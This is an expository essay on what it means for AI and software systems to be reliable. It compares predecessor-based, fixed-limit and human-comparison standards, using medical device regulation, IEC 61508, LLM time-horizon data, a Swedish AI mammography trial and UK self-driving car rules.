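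Error control delays improvement when the updates are good. In a simulation where each proposal was four points better than the last approved model on both measures, sensitivity averaged 75.3% under BAC, 77.1% under Reset and 79.0% under Blind. The final models were almost equally good, so the lower averages came mostly from the delay. Error control can also fail when the ranking of models keeps changing. In a simulation where worse models looked better at certain times, sensitivity averaged 68.7% under BAC, compared with 71.2% for keeping the original model.

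These simulations, with 50 runs of each, show that bio-creep can happen under a rule that sounds reasonable, but not how often it affects real devices. Preventing bio-creep also does not solve the separate problem of a poor predecessor. If A were the first approved model, B could pass under BAC or BABR, given enough data, and neither policy would require B's successors to improve much further.

### Substantial equivalence

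US medical device law relies heavily on comparison. Under the 510(k) process, a maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate, as Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) describe in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. The predicate may have reached the market the same way, so a new device can come at the end of a long chain of comparisons. As under Reset, each comparison could be sound and the last device still be much worse than the first. The French railway rule is stricter about the comparator, which must have a good operating record.

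Updates to a device raise the same problem. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally approved "locked" algorithms and reviewed any later changes separately. In 2019 it proposed letting makers of learning software release updates without further review once it had approved their planned changes and a protocol for checking them. The proposal didn't specify how such a protocol should work, so Feng and colleagues designed their policies. They note that a maker might argue for Baseline on the grounds that the law only requires a model to do better than care without one.

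Congress put a version of the idea into law in December 2022. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the FDA to clear a "predetermined change control plan" with a device, so the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new submission. A changed 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate, and later devices can use only the version cleared before those changes as their predicate. Updates under a plan therefore have a fixed reference, which limits bio-creep. But each new 510(k) clearance still creates a new possible predicate, so losses could build up from one clearance to the next.

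### Replies to the objection

One reply is to compare every version with the same fixed model. This stops small losses from adding up, although the Baseline results show that it can also let a developer lose earlier gains. But if the fixed model is poor, other poor models can still pass. If it is A, for example, a model that fails on 39 cases in 100 will pass for as long as the rule is in force.

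A better rule would allow only comparators that someone has already accepted as adequate, as the French rule does. Nobody should accept A for high-stakes use, so B could no longer pass by beating it. If C is an accepted comparator, B fails, and D passes if the rule tolerates a small loss. These verdicts are sensible, but they depend on an earlier judgement that C was adequate. Either somebody judged C against an absolute standard, or they compared it with another adequate system, and then the same question arises about that system. Somebody eventually has to make an absolute judgement, which comparison then extends to later models.

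That can still be useful, especially if the first judgement rests on years of experience. The experience has to come from a similar enough job, though. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a guidance component from Ariane 4. The belief that the new rocket would not put more strain on the component was wrong, and the first Ariane 5 flight ended in an explosion.

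Requiring a larger improvement is less promising, because no single margin suits both good and bad predecessors. To bring A's failure rate down to 1%, a rule would have to require a fortyfold reduction in failures. Under the same rule, a successor to C could fail on no more than 1 case in 8,000, so a model that halved C's failures would not count as reliable. The margin could instead vary with the predecessor, for example 39 points for a successor to A and zero for a successor to C. But a margin of $m = p_{\text{old}} - L$ turns the requirement $p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} - m$ into $p_{\text{new}} \le L$, which is an absolute limit.

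A more direct solution is to keep the comparison and add the limit openly:

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} - m \quad \text{and} \quad p_{\text{new}} \le L.$$

With $L$ at 1%, B fails, which answers the objection. D meets the limit but fails the comparison if $m$ is zero. Refusing to replace C with D is a sensible release policy because it protects people who already use C. But D would fail on 6 cases in 1,000 even if C had never existed, and a hospital that has never used C has no reason to think less of D because of C. The limit is therefore enough to decide whether D is reliable, and the comparison is more useful for deciding whether to release it.

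Finally, a developer could claim only that B is "more reliable than A". The objection doesn't apply to that claim, but the claim leaves "reliable" undefined, and some users may take it to mean more than the developer intended. Hatherley warns that people may defer to a model's answer because they assume the latest version must be better.

### Replacing a poor model that is already in use

The main argument for comparison still holds despite the objection, since a hospital that has to use one of the two models should replace A with B. But someone can accept that while denying that B is reliable. And if doctors working alone would fail on only 20 cases in 100, the hospital should use neither model.

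Calling B reliable could even make the hospital's results worse, although B is the better model. Suppose doctors distrust A and catch half of its failures, so that 20 cases in 100 go wrong for patients. If they hear that B is reliable and stop checking, 36 in 100 will go wrong.

### What a predecessor's record can prove

A buyer may have years of records for the old model and only a short trial of the new one, so it would help if the old record could count as evidence about the new model. It mostly can't under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, because past use counts only if it comes from an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) think this wastes relevant evidence. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, they look at what could justify a claim that the new system is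 no worse than the old one.

A better development process makes a better system likely, but a particular system could still be an unusually poor product of a good process. Fixing known bugs can also improve a system, though fixes can introduce new ones. The argument that a new system is no less reliable than the old one is strongest when the new system consists of the old one plus an independent safety monitor. If the monitor works as intended, the new system fails only on cases where the old one failed, so its failure probability can't be higher. Developers can rarely make this argument about a retrained machine learning model, because retraining usually causes some negative flips, which are errors on cases the old model got right.

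Even a well-supported claim of "no worse" may not prove much. Littlewood and colleagues consider an assessor who knows the old system's failure probability and has confidence $c$ that the new system's is no higher. If the assessor knows nothing else, the new system's expected failure probability could be as high as

$$1 - c\,(1 - p_{\text{old}}).$$

If we are completely certain that a successor to C is no worse than C, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.5%, which is C's own rate. At 90% confidence, the bound rises to about 10.5%, because in the worst case a successor that is worse than C fails every time. The poor-predecessor objection applies here too, because for a successor to A, even complete certainty can't bring the bound below 40%.

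Tests of the new system rule out the most extreme possibilities. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 cases and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case estimate for the new system is 1.04 failures per 1,000 cases. No amount of further testing brings that estimate below 1 in 1,000, because the assessor has stated no grounds for thinking either system is better than that.

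#### Why the old distribution can be too optimistic

An assessor can do better by assigning a probability to each failure rate that the old system might have. Such a distribution is called a prior when it describes what someone believes before seeing new test results. Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old system's distribution as the new system's prior can make the new system look better than the evidence justifies. This can happen even when the new system is certainly no worse than the old one, which makes the choice of prior seem cautious.

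A simplified example shows why. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the old system is good and fails once in 10,000 cases, and a 10% chance that it is poor and fails once in 10. The table compares two sets of beliefs about the new system, both consistent with it being no worse than the old one.

| | Same as the old system | Better only if the old system is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate if the old system is good (90% chance) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
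| Failure rate if the old system is poor (10% chance) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected failure probability before testing | 1.01% | 0.11% |
| Expected failure probability after 100 successes | 0.010% | 0.049% |

The first column looks more cautious before testing, but after 100 successes its estimate is about five times lower than the second column's. A system that fails once in 10 cases would almost certainly fail at least once in 100, so the successes practically rule it out. A system that fails once in 100 cases has a 37% chance of passing all 100, so it remains a real possibility. Improving a very bad system to a mediocre one makes its remaining faults harder to detect, and the old distribution doesn't account for this.

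The gap can grow with more testing. In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, the old system's expected failure probability is about 1 in 1,000, and the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. After 100,000 successes, the old distribution would give an estimate of about 1 in 112,000, but the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs is about 1 in 38,000. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the new system is no worse, the worst case is about 1 in 8,800.

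Their estimates are deliberately pessimistic, and they accept that assessors will sometimes need a less cautious method. One way to get a better result is to find evidence that the old system might have no faults. That may be possible for a simple safety device, but it is much harder for a machine learning model because engineers lack the means to prove such software correct, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

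#### How much testing an old record can save

Zhao and colleagues apply this approach to self-driving cars. They assume that a company starts out 90% confident that its car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The company then needs about 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If it later replaces the car's software and is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If it is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles, and if it is 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the strong initial confidence applied only to the old version.

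A very long record for the old version can increase the amount of testing the new one needs, an effect Zhao and colleagues call "too good to be true". At first, more miles without a death make both versions look safer. But as the old record gets close to perfect, it also becomes more plausible that the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one is worse.

Old evidence usually counts for less than new evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has operated in winter and now has to operate in summer. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter successes replace only about 120 summer ones. Only the conditions change in this example, and the paper leaves changes to the system itself for later work.

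Pooling old and new results as if they came from one system can hide a serious decline. Suppose the old model failed on 50 of 10,000 cases and the new one fails on 50 of 1,000. The pooled failure rate is about 0.9%, although the new model fails on 5% of cases. If the old model had been tested on only 1,000 cases and failed on 5, the pooled rate would be about 2.8%, much closer to the new model's 5%. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) points out that the more data there is on the old system, the more slowly the estimate approaches the new system's true failure rate. It recommends asking experts how the changes are likely to affect reliability and including their answers in the estimate.

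## Reliable as failing less often than a fixed limit

The simplest absolute definition counts a model as reliable for a particular use if its failure probability in that use is at most a stated limit ($p \le p_{\max}$), and if someone has shown this with a stated level of confidence. If the limit is 1%, C and D are reliable and A and B are not, regardless of the order in which they were released. Because this definition doesn't compare a model with its predecessor, the first model needs no special test, and a later model can't qualify just by improving on a poor one.

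The definition is only as good as the limit, though, and some limits are much easier to write down than to check.

### Tolerances and integrity levels

A model that forecasts a quantity is almost never exactly right, so someone has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. Aman and colleagues built this choice into a measure they call REL, for "reliability threshold estimate". With $o_i$ and $f_i$ again as the electricity used and the forecast, and $e$ as the tolerance,

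$$\text{REL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i, \qquad C_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |f_i - o_i|/o_i < e \\ 0 & \text{if } |f_i - o_i|/o_i = e \\ -1 & \text{if } |f_i - o_i|/o_i > e \end{cases}$$

The paper describes REL as the frequency of acceptable errors, but REL is actually the share of forecasts within the tolerance minus the share outside it. A model that stays within the tolerance half the time therefore scores zero. The paper's best model for predicting a university campus's electricity use on weekday afternoons scored 91%, so about 95.5% of its forecasts were within the tolerance.

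The tolerance depends on what the forecast is for. Aman and colleagues and their expert advisers set it at 5% for those afternoon forecasts, which help a utility to prevent blackouts, and at 15% for planning upgrades to single buildings. For one teaching building, more sophisticated models scored better on two standard error measures, but a simple average for each day of the week scored better on REL. REL has no pass mark, so it defines "reliable" only when someone adds one.

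The safety standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a limit on how often a safety function may fail. Engineers use a risk assessment to decide which level each function needs.

| Level | Functions needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Functions needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
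| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The middle column is for functions like an emergency shutdown, which might sit idle for years. Model D's 6 failures in 1,000 cases would fall within SIL 2 in that column, but the column wouldn't apply if D handled ten cases an hour. If all its failures were dangerous, D would then have 0.06 dangerous failures an hour, 6,000 times the SIL 1 limit. The standard also has requirements for design quality and redundancy, so a low failure rate alone isn't enough to meet any level.

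### Reliability over a run of tasks

A limit can also apply to $(1-p)^n$, the chance of completing $n$ tasks without a failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define a language model's reliability as this chance. A buyer who wanted a 95% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure would need a model that fails on no more than about 1 task in 1,950.

Their method for estimating this probability is HIP-LLM, short for "hierarchical imprecise probability". The hierarchy's three layers are kinds of task, such as basic Python problems and data-science problems, the domains they belong to, such as coding, and the whole model. Within a domain, results on one kind of task influence the estimates for the others, because the skills overlap. The estimate for a kind of task with few test results therefore relies partly on results from other tasks in the domain. Results in one domain, such as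 coding, don't affect the estimates for another, such as reading. HIP-LLM then weights each estimate by how often the user has that kind of task.

HIP-LLM is "imprecise" because it repeats the calculation for a range of priors and reports the highest and lowest answers. A prior works rather like a set of imagined test results, and assessors rarely know enough to justify one particular set. In a simplified version, suppose assessors would accept anything from one to three imagined successes and from one to three imagined failures. If a model then succeeds on 9 of 10 real tasks, its expected success rate is between 71% and 86%. If it succeeds on 900 of 1,000, the range shrinks to between 89.7% and 89.9%.

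Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried HIP-LLM on four models, all since overtaken by newer ones, using two coding tests and two reading tests. They had no records of real use, so they weighted the tests by size, which gave the reading tests about 85% of the weight. With those weights, Claude Sonnet 4.5's test scores imply an 81% chance of success on the next task and a 12% chance of completing ten in a row. The results for GPT-4o are inconsistent. Its test scores imply a 68% chance of success on the next task, but the plotted estimates put all four models between 80% and 87%, with GPT-4o just behind Sonnet 4.5.

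HIP-LLM was also tested in simulations where the true success rate was known to be 58.6%. With small samples and the correct operational profile, its central estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, while three simpler methods gave single estimates between 57.5% and 58.0%. In one simulation with ten times as much data, HIP-LLM was off by about one percentage point and the simpler methods by less than 0.3. So the argument for HIP-LLM is that it shows how much the estimate depends on the prior, not that it is more accurate.

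The formula $(1-p)^n$ also assumes that each task starts in a fresh chat, so it doesn't cover AI agents that carry their memory and mistakes from one task to the next.

### How the stakes set the limit

Suppose a person can check each of a model's outputs at a cost of $c$, and every failure that nobody catches costs $L$. If the check catches every failure, checking costs $c$ per case. Not checking costs $pL$ per case on average. Unchecked use is therefore cheaper only if

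$$pL < c, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{c}{L}.$$

If a check costs 20 dollars and an undetected failure costs 200,000, the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 cases. All four models fail far more often than that. Using D without checks would save 20 dollars per case in checking but cost an average of 1,200 dollars per case in failures. D would be reliable enough to use unchecked only if a failure cost less than about 3,300 dollars.

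Real checks miss some failures. If a check catches only a share $d$ of failures, the limit becomes $c/(dL)$. With $d$ at 80%, the limit loosens from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 8,000, because the check prevents fewer failures. The rule compares only checked and unchecked use, so a buyer still has to decide whether either is worthwhile. With a very poor check, unchecked use could look attractive when the sensible choice would be to use no model at all.

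The rule explains why a model can be reliable enough for one job and not for another. A shop that uses D to sort product photos might lose two dollars per failure, so it would waste money by paying someone 20 dollars to check a result.

### How much testing a limit needs

To have 95% confidence in a limit, testers need enough independent tests that a model right at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

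$$(1-p_{\max})^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_{\max})} \approx \frac{3}{p_{\max}}.$$

A limit of 1 in 100 requires 299 tests without a failure, a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956. A single failure raises the number of tests needed, to 473 in all for a limit of 1 in 100.

These are the minimum test sizes, and a good model can easily fail a test this short. D's true failure rate is comfortably below 1%, yet it has only about a 17% chance of completing 299 cases without a failure. A test of 3,300 cases that allows up to 23 failures has the same 5% risk of passing a model at the limit, and D would pass it about four times in five. The closer a model's failure rate is to the limit, the more test cases it takes to show whether the rate is above or below it.

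The calculation also assumes that the test cases are a random sample from the operational profile and that testers can recognise a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, warn that these conditions are very demanding even for a limit of 1 in 1,000. After a model is updated, testers have to start again unless they have strong grounds for relying on the old model's record.

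#### Limits near one in a billion

Some industries need far stricter limits. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a catastrophic failure in an airliner has to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the working life of all aircraft of that type. That can mean up to a billion flights, so the limit is roughly one failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this limit would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The limit also needs to be strict because an aircraft has many critical systems.

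Testing can't demonstrate a failure rate this low. By the rule above, 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and one failure would still be too little data for a good estimate.

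Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance that the system will run for another $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

So a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about a 0.1% chance of running for another million. An observer can be more confident than this only by having been more confident before the tests, and then most of the confidence comes from something other than the tests.

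Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In one dataset that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for six programs to estimate how long it would take to reach one failure per billion ten-hour flights. Finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

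Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the others are more likely to fail too. A group of machine learning models could also fail together, for example when they are all given the same blurred scan.

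Butler and Finelli allow an exception that matters for machine learning. Testing takes much less time if a system handles few cases in real use but can be tested quickly. For a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, the testing time falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. A model that reads scans could likewise be tested on years' worth of scans in an afternoon. But somebody has to know the right answer for every scan, and testing against a limit of one failure in a billion would take three billion scans.

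Engineers do certify aircraft, so their confidence must also come from understanding how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby show that if assessors are 95% confident from the design alone that a system has no faults, $n$ hours of successful testing can justify expecting another $10n$ hours without failure, instead of an even chance of another $n$. They consider that kind of confidence infeasible for machine learning at present. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 while acknowledging that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

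### How the required level changes a model's apparent ability

A model can look very capable at one level of reliability and quite limited at another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by "time horizon". A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its 80% horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time.

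In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes. These estimates were already uncertain. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a member of METR's staff, put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to test the model properly. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

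High-stakes use needs success rates far above 80%, where there is little direct evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model that fills the gap. It assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of a task, with time again measured by how long a person would take. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

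$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

For a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours, this gives:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4 seconds |

A developer could truthfully say this model can do a day's work, but a buyer whose limit is 1 failure in 100 could trust it unchecked with only seven minutes' work.

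#### How well the data fit

The constant-hazard model gets the direction right but seems to overestimate success on short tasks. It implies that the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon. METR's figures for GPT-5, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon, a ratio of 18%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the February estimates put the 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes, which is 7% of the 50% horizon, whereas the model would have predicted about 4 hours 40 minutes.

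Differences between tasks could explain this. A constant hazard implies that all tasks of the same length are equally hard, but some ten-minute tasks may need a skill the model lacks, and it will fail those even though they are short. The 99% horizon could then be much shorter than the table suggests. Drawing a logistic curve (a common S-shaped alternative) through GPT-5's 50% and 80% figures would put its 99% horizon at about 30 seconds, compared with two minutes under a constant hazard.

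A task's length is an imperfect guide to its difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly differed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model with an eight-hour horizon and a constant hazard should fail about fifteen times as often on the 30-minute tasks as on the 2-minute ones.

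The human times are also uncertain, because METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a consistent error in these times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the rate at which horizons double changed by under 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how long a task a buyer can safely hand over.

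The mix of tasks matters too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. A long horizon on software tasks is weak evidence that a model can do that kind of work.

The 50% horizon can still be useful. When a developer can test programs and discard the failures with little effort, a model that succeeds half the time may save a great deal of work. The stricter horizons matter when checking takes a lot of effort or a failure does damage before anyone notices.

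### Objections to fixed limits

Any exact limit looks arbitrary. If the limit is 1%, a model that fails on 99 of 10,000 cases is reliable and one that fails on 101 is not, though no user could tell them apart. Basing the limit on the consequences of failure helps, but people disagree about how to weigh them, especially when a failure can kill someone. The essay *AI demands unprecedented reliability* argues that growing dependence on AI requires more reliability than any earlier technology has achieved, but its author can "only guess" how much would be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest failure rates of about $10^{-9}$ for fatal accidents in aircraft and cars and $10^{-12}$ for threats to humanity's existence, but call such figures speculative.

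In many cases, a rough limit can be enough to decide whether to check a model's outputs. Suppose a check costs 20 dollars and estimates of the loss from a failure range from 20,000 dollars to 2 million. The limit is then between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. D fails more often than any limit in that range, so its outputs are worth checking whichever estimate is right.

A limit might also give developers a reason to stop improving a system that meets it. British safety practice deals with this by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so even a tolerable risk must be reduced if the cost is reasonable. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software's reliability is important for showing that a system meets this requirement. Ashmore accepts that measurement won't always be practical, so standards are unlikely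 to require it. Developers who only follow a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk.

Rare failures are a more serious problem, because they may never appear in testing. A fault that causes one failure in 100,000 cases has about a 74% chance of staying hidden through all 29,956 tests used to check a limit of 1 in 10,000. The test can still be right about the total failure rate, because a fault this rare fits within the limit, but passing it doesn't show that the model has no faults. Testers can include extra cases of a rare condition they know about, such as an unusual disease, and adjust the result for its rarity. They can't do this for a condition nobody has thought of, and if that condition becomes common, the old failure rate no longer applies.

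A limit also needs a minimum coverage to go with it, so that a model can't meet it just by abstaining.

Finally, a single limit treats all failures alike. Suppose two models each fail on 5 cases in 1,000. Every failure of the first model costs 100 dollars, while one in five failures of the second costs 200,000 dollars. The average loss per case is 50 cents for the first model and about 200 dollars for the second. If checking a case costs 20 dollars, only the first model is worth using unchecked.

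The cost rule extends easily to this situation. If failures of grade $k$ happen with probability $p_k$ and cost $L_k$, unchecked use is cheaper when

$$\sum_k p_k L_k < c.$$

Engineers more often set a separate limit for each grade. In one method that IEC 61508 offers as guidance, an accident that kills one person can be tolerable at a rate below 1 in 100,000 per year, provided reducing the risk further would cost more than it is worth. For an accident that kills several people, the rate has to be below 1 in a million.

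Separate limits account for severity, but it is harder to show that a model meets them. If the worst failure would cost 200 million dollars and a check still costs 20 dollars, the limit for that failure alone is at most 1 in 10 million. Showing that a model meets this limit would take about 30 million tests without a failure of that kind.

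## Reliable as at least as good as people or current practice

If no model read a patient's scan, a doctor would usually read it, so the doctor is a more natural comparator than an earlier model. On this view, a model is reliable if it fails no more often than the people or the practice it would replace:

$$p_{\text{model}} \le p_{\text{practice}} + m,$$

where $m$ is a non-inferiority margin, which can be zero. If the model would only assist doctors, the comparison is between doctors with the model and doctors without it.

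Suppose doctors working alone fail on 20 cases in 100. With no margin, C and D are reliable and A and B are not. But if the doctors fail on only 1 case in 1,000, none of the four models is reliable.

### Superiority and non-inferiority

A new practice is superior if it is better than the old one. It is non-inferior if it is no worse, or worse by less than the margin. A hospital might accept a non-inferior practice if it has some other advantage, such as saving doctors' time.

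To test either claim, researchers can estimate the ratio $R$ of the new failure rate to the old one, with a 95% confidence interval. They can claim superiority if the whole interval is below 1, and non-inferiority with a 20% margin if it is below 1.2. A result of "no significant difference" may support neither claim. If the interval runs from 0.3 to 3, the new practice could fail about a third as often as the old one or three times as often.

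### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest test of this kind in cancer screening took place in Sweden, where researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. With AI, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas on the riskier ones. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

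The main measure of failure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings after the last screening found no cancer. This measure is imperfect because some interval cancers were not visible at the last screening. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 20–30% of interval cancers in earlier studies had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram.

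Lång and colleagues set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, after weighing the cancers against the radiologists' workload. That margin would allow about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women, based on the rate in the group without AI. The table combines the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) with the workload figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

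| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates is 0.88. A standard approximation gives its confidence interval:

$$0.88 \times \exp\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{82} + \tfrac{1}{93}}\right) = 0.65 \text{ to } 1.18.$$

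The upper end is below 1.2, so screening with AI was non-inferior. It is also above 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The data are compatible with 35% fewer to 18% more interval cancers, although the press text in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% difference as a reduction due to AI.

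By the same formula, just two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper end of the confidence interval above 1.2. With this many cancers, AI-supported screening would have had only about a one in four chance of passing if it were exactly as good as double reading. Failing a non-inferiority test is therefore weak evidence that a practice is worse.

#### The gain in sensitivity

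Sensitivity improved by a statistically significant amount, but it's less clear how much the women benefited. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, the number of interval cancers should have fallen much more. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that the next screening would have found, and others may never have caused harm. Finding harmless cancers also raises measured sensitivity, because they count as correct detections.

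Hernström and colleagues give some reassurance about this, since 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and there was no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless. Later rounds of screening should show how many of the extra cancers were simply found earlier.

#### What the trial tested

The trial compared two ways of organising screening that both included radiologists, so it doesn't show that Transpara would be reliable on its own. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI. The software failed to process mammograms for 342 women. Radiologists read these mammograms in the usual way, and the researchers still counted the women in the AI group. That is a sensible way to test a practice, but it means a software failure didn't necessarily count against the AI.

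The evidence also comes from one version of one program, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists in one country. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), adds that the trial did not assess long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness.

Although the trial was comparative, it included an absolute limit. Lång and colleagues could have stopped it if radiologists with AI were finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. In an interim check on 80,000 women, the rate was 6.1 per 1,000.

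### Careful and competent drivers

British law compares self-driving vehicles with drivers who are better than average. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at ensuring that the vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and make the roads safer overall. The government published a draft in June 2026 (*Automated vehicles*, 2026), and the consultation was due to close on 9 September (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the full regulatory framework is expected by late 2027.

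The average driver is a lower standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose such drivers cover 10% of all miles and cause 40% of crashes. Everyone else then has a crash rate a third below the average. A self-driving car with a crash rate 20% below the average would be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. The draft therefore calls for human data from comparable places and circumstances, and from British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the rules.

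The government decided against a numerical target because it expects self-driving vehicles to drive too few miles in Britain to test one soon, and because crash records are incomplete. Its ten draft principles instead describe how a vehicle should behave, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. This assumes that a vehicle that behaves like a careful driver will crash as rarely as one. That is less certain for a machine than for a person, because a machine may have weaknesses that a test designed around human drivers doesn't cover. The Act also requires yearly monitoring, which could reveal such weaknesses once the vehicles are on the road.

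#### Crash records

The crash comparisons the government cites come from Waymo's driverless cars in the United States. Waymo's research covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. It also found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists. A separate study of insurance claims, using Waymo data, covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

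The government treats this as evidence about the average driver, but the gap is large enough to matter for the stricter standard too. If careful drivers crashed a third less often than average, as in the invented example, their rate of serious-injury crashes would still be more than four times Waymo's. This evidence covers one company's cars in the places where they drive, and may not carry over to British roads or other companies.

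It also provides little evidence about deaths. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022) puts the US rate at about one death per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles. Without other evidence, we would need about 300 million miles with no deaths to be 95% confident that a car does no worse than human drivers.

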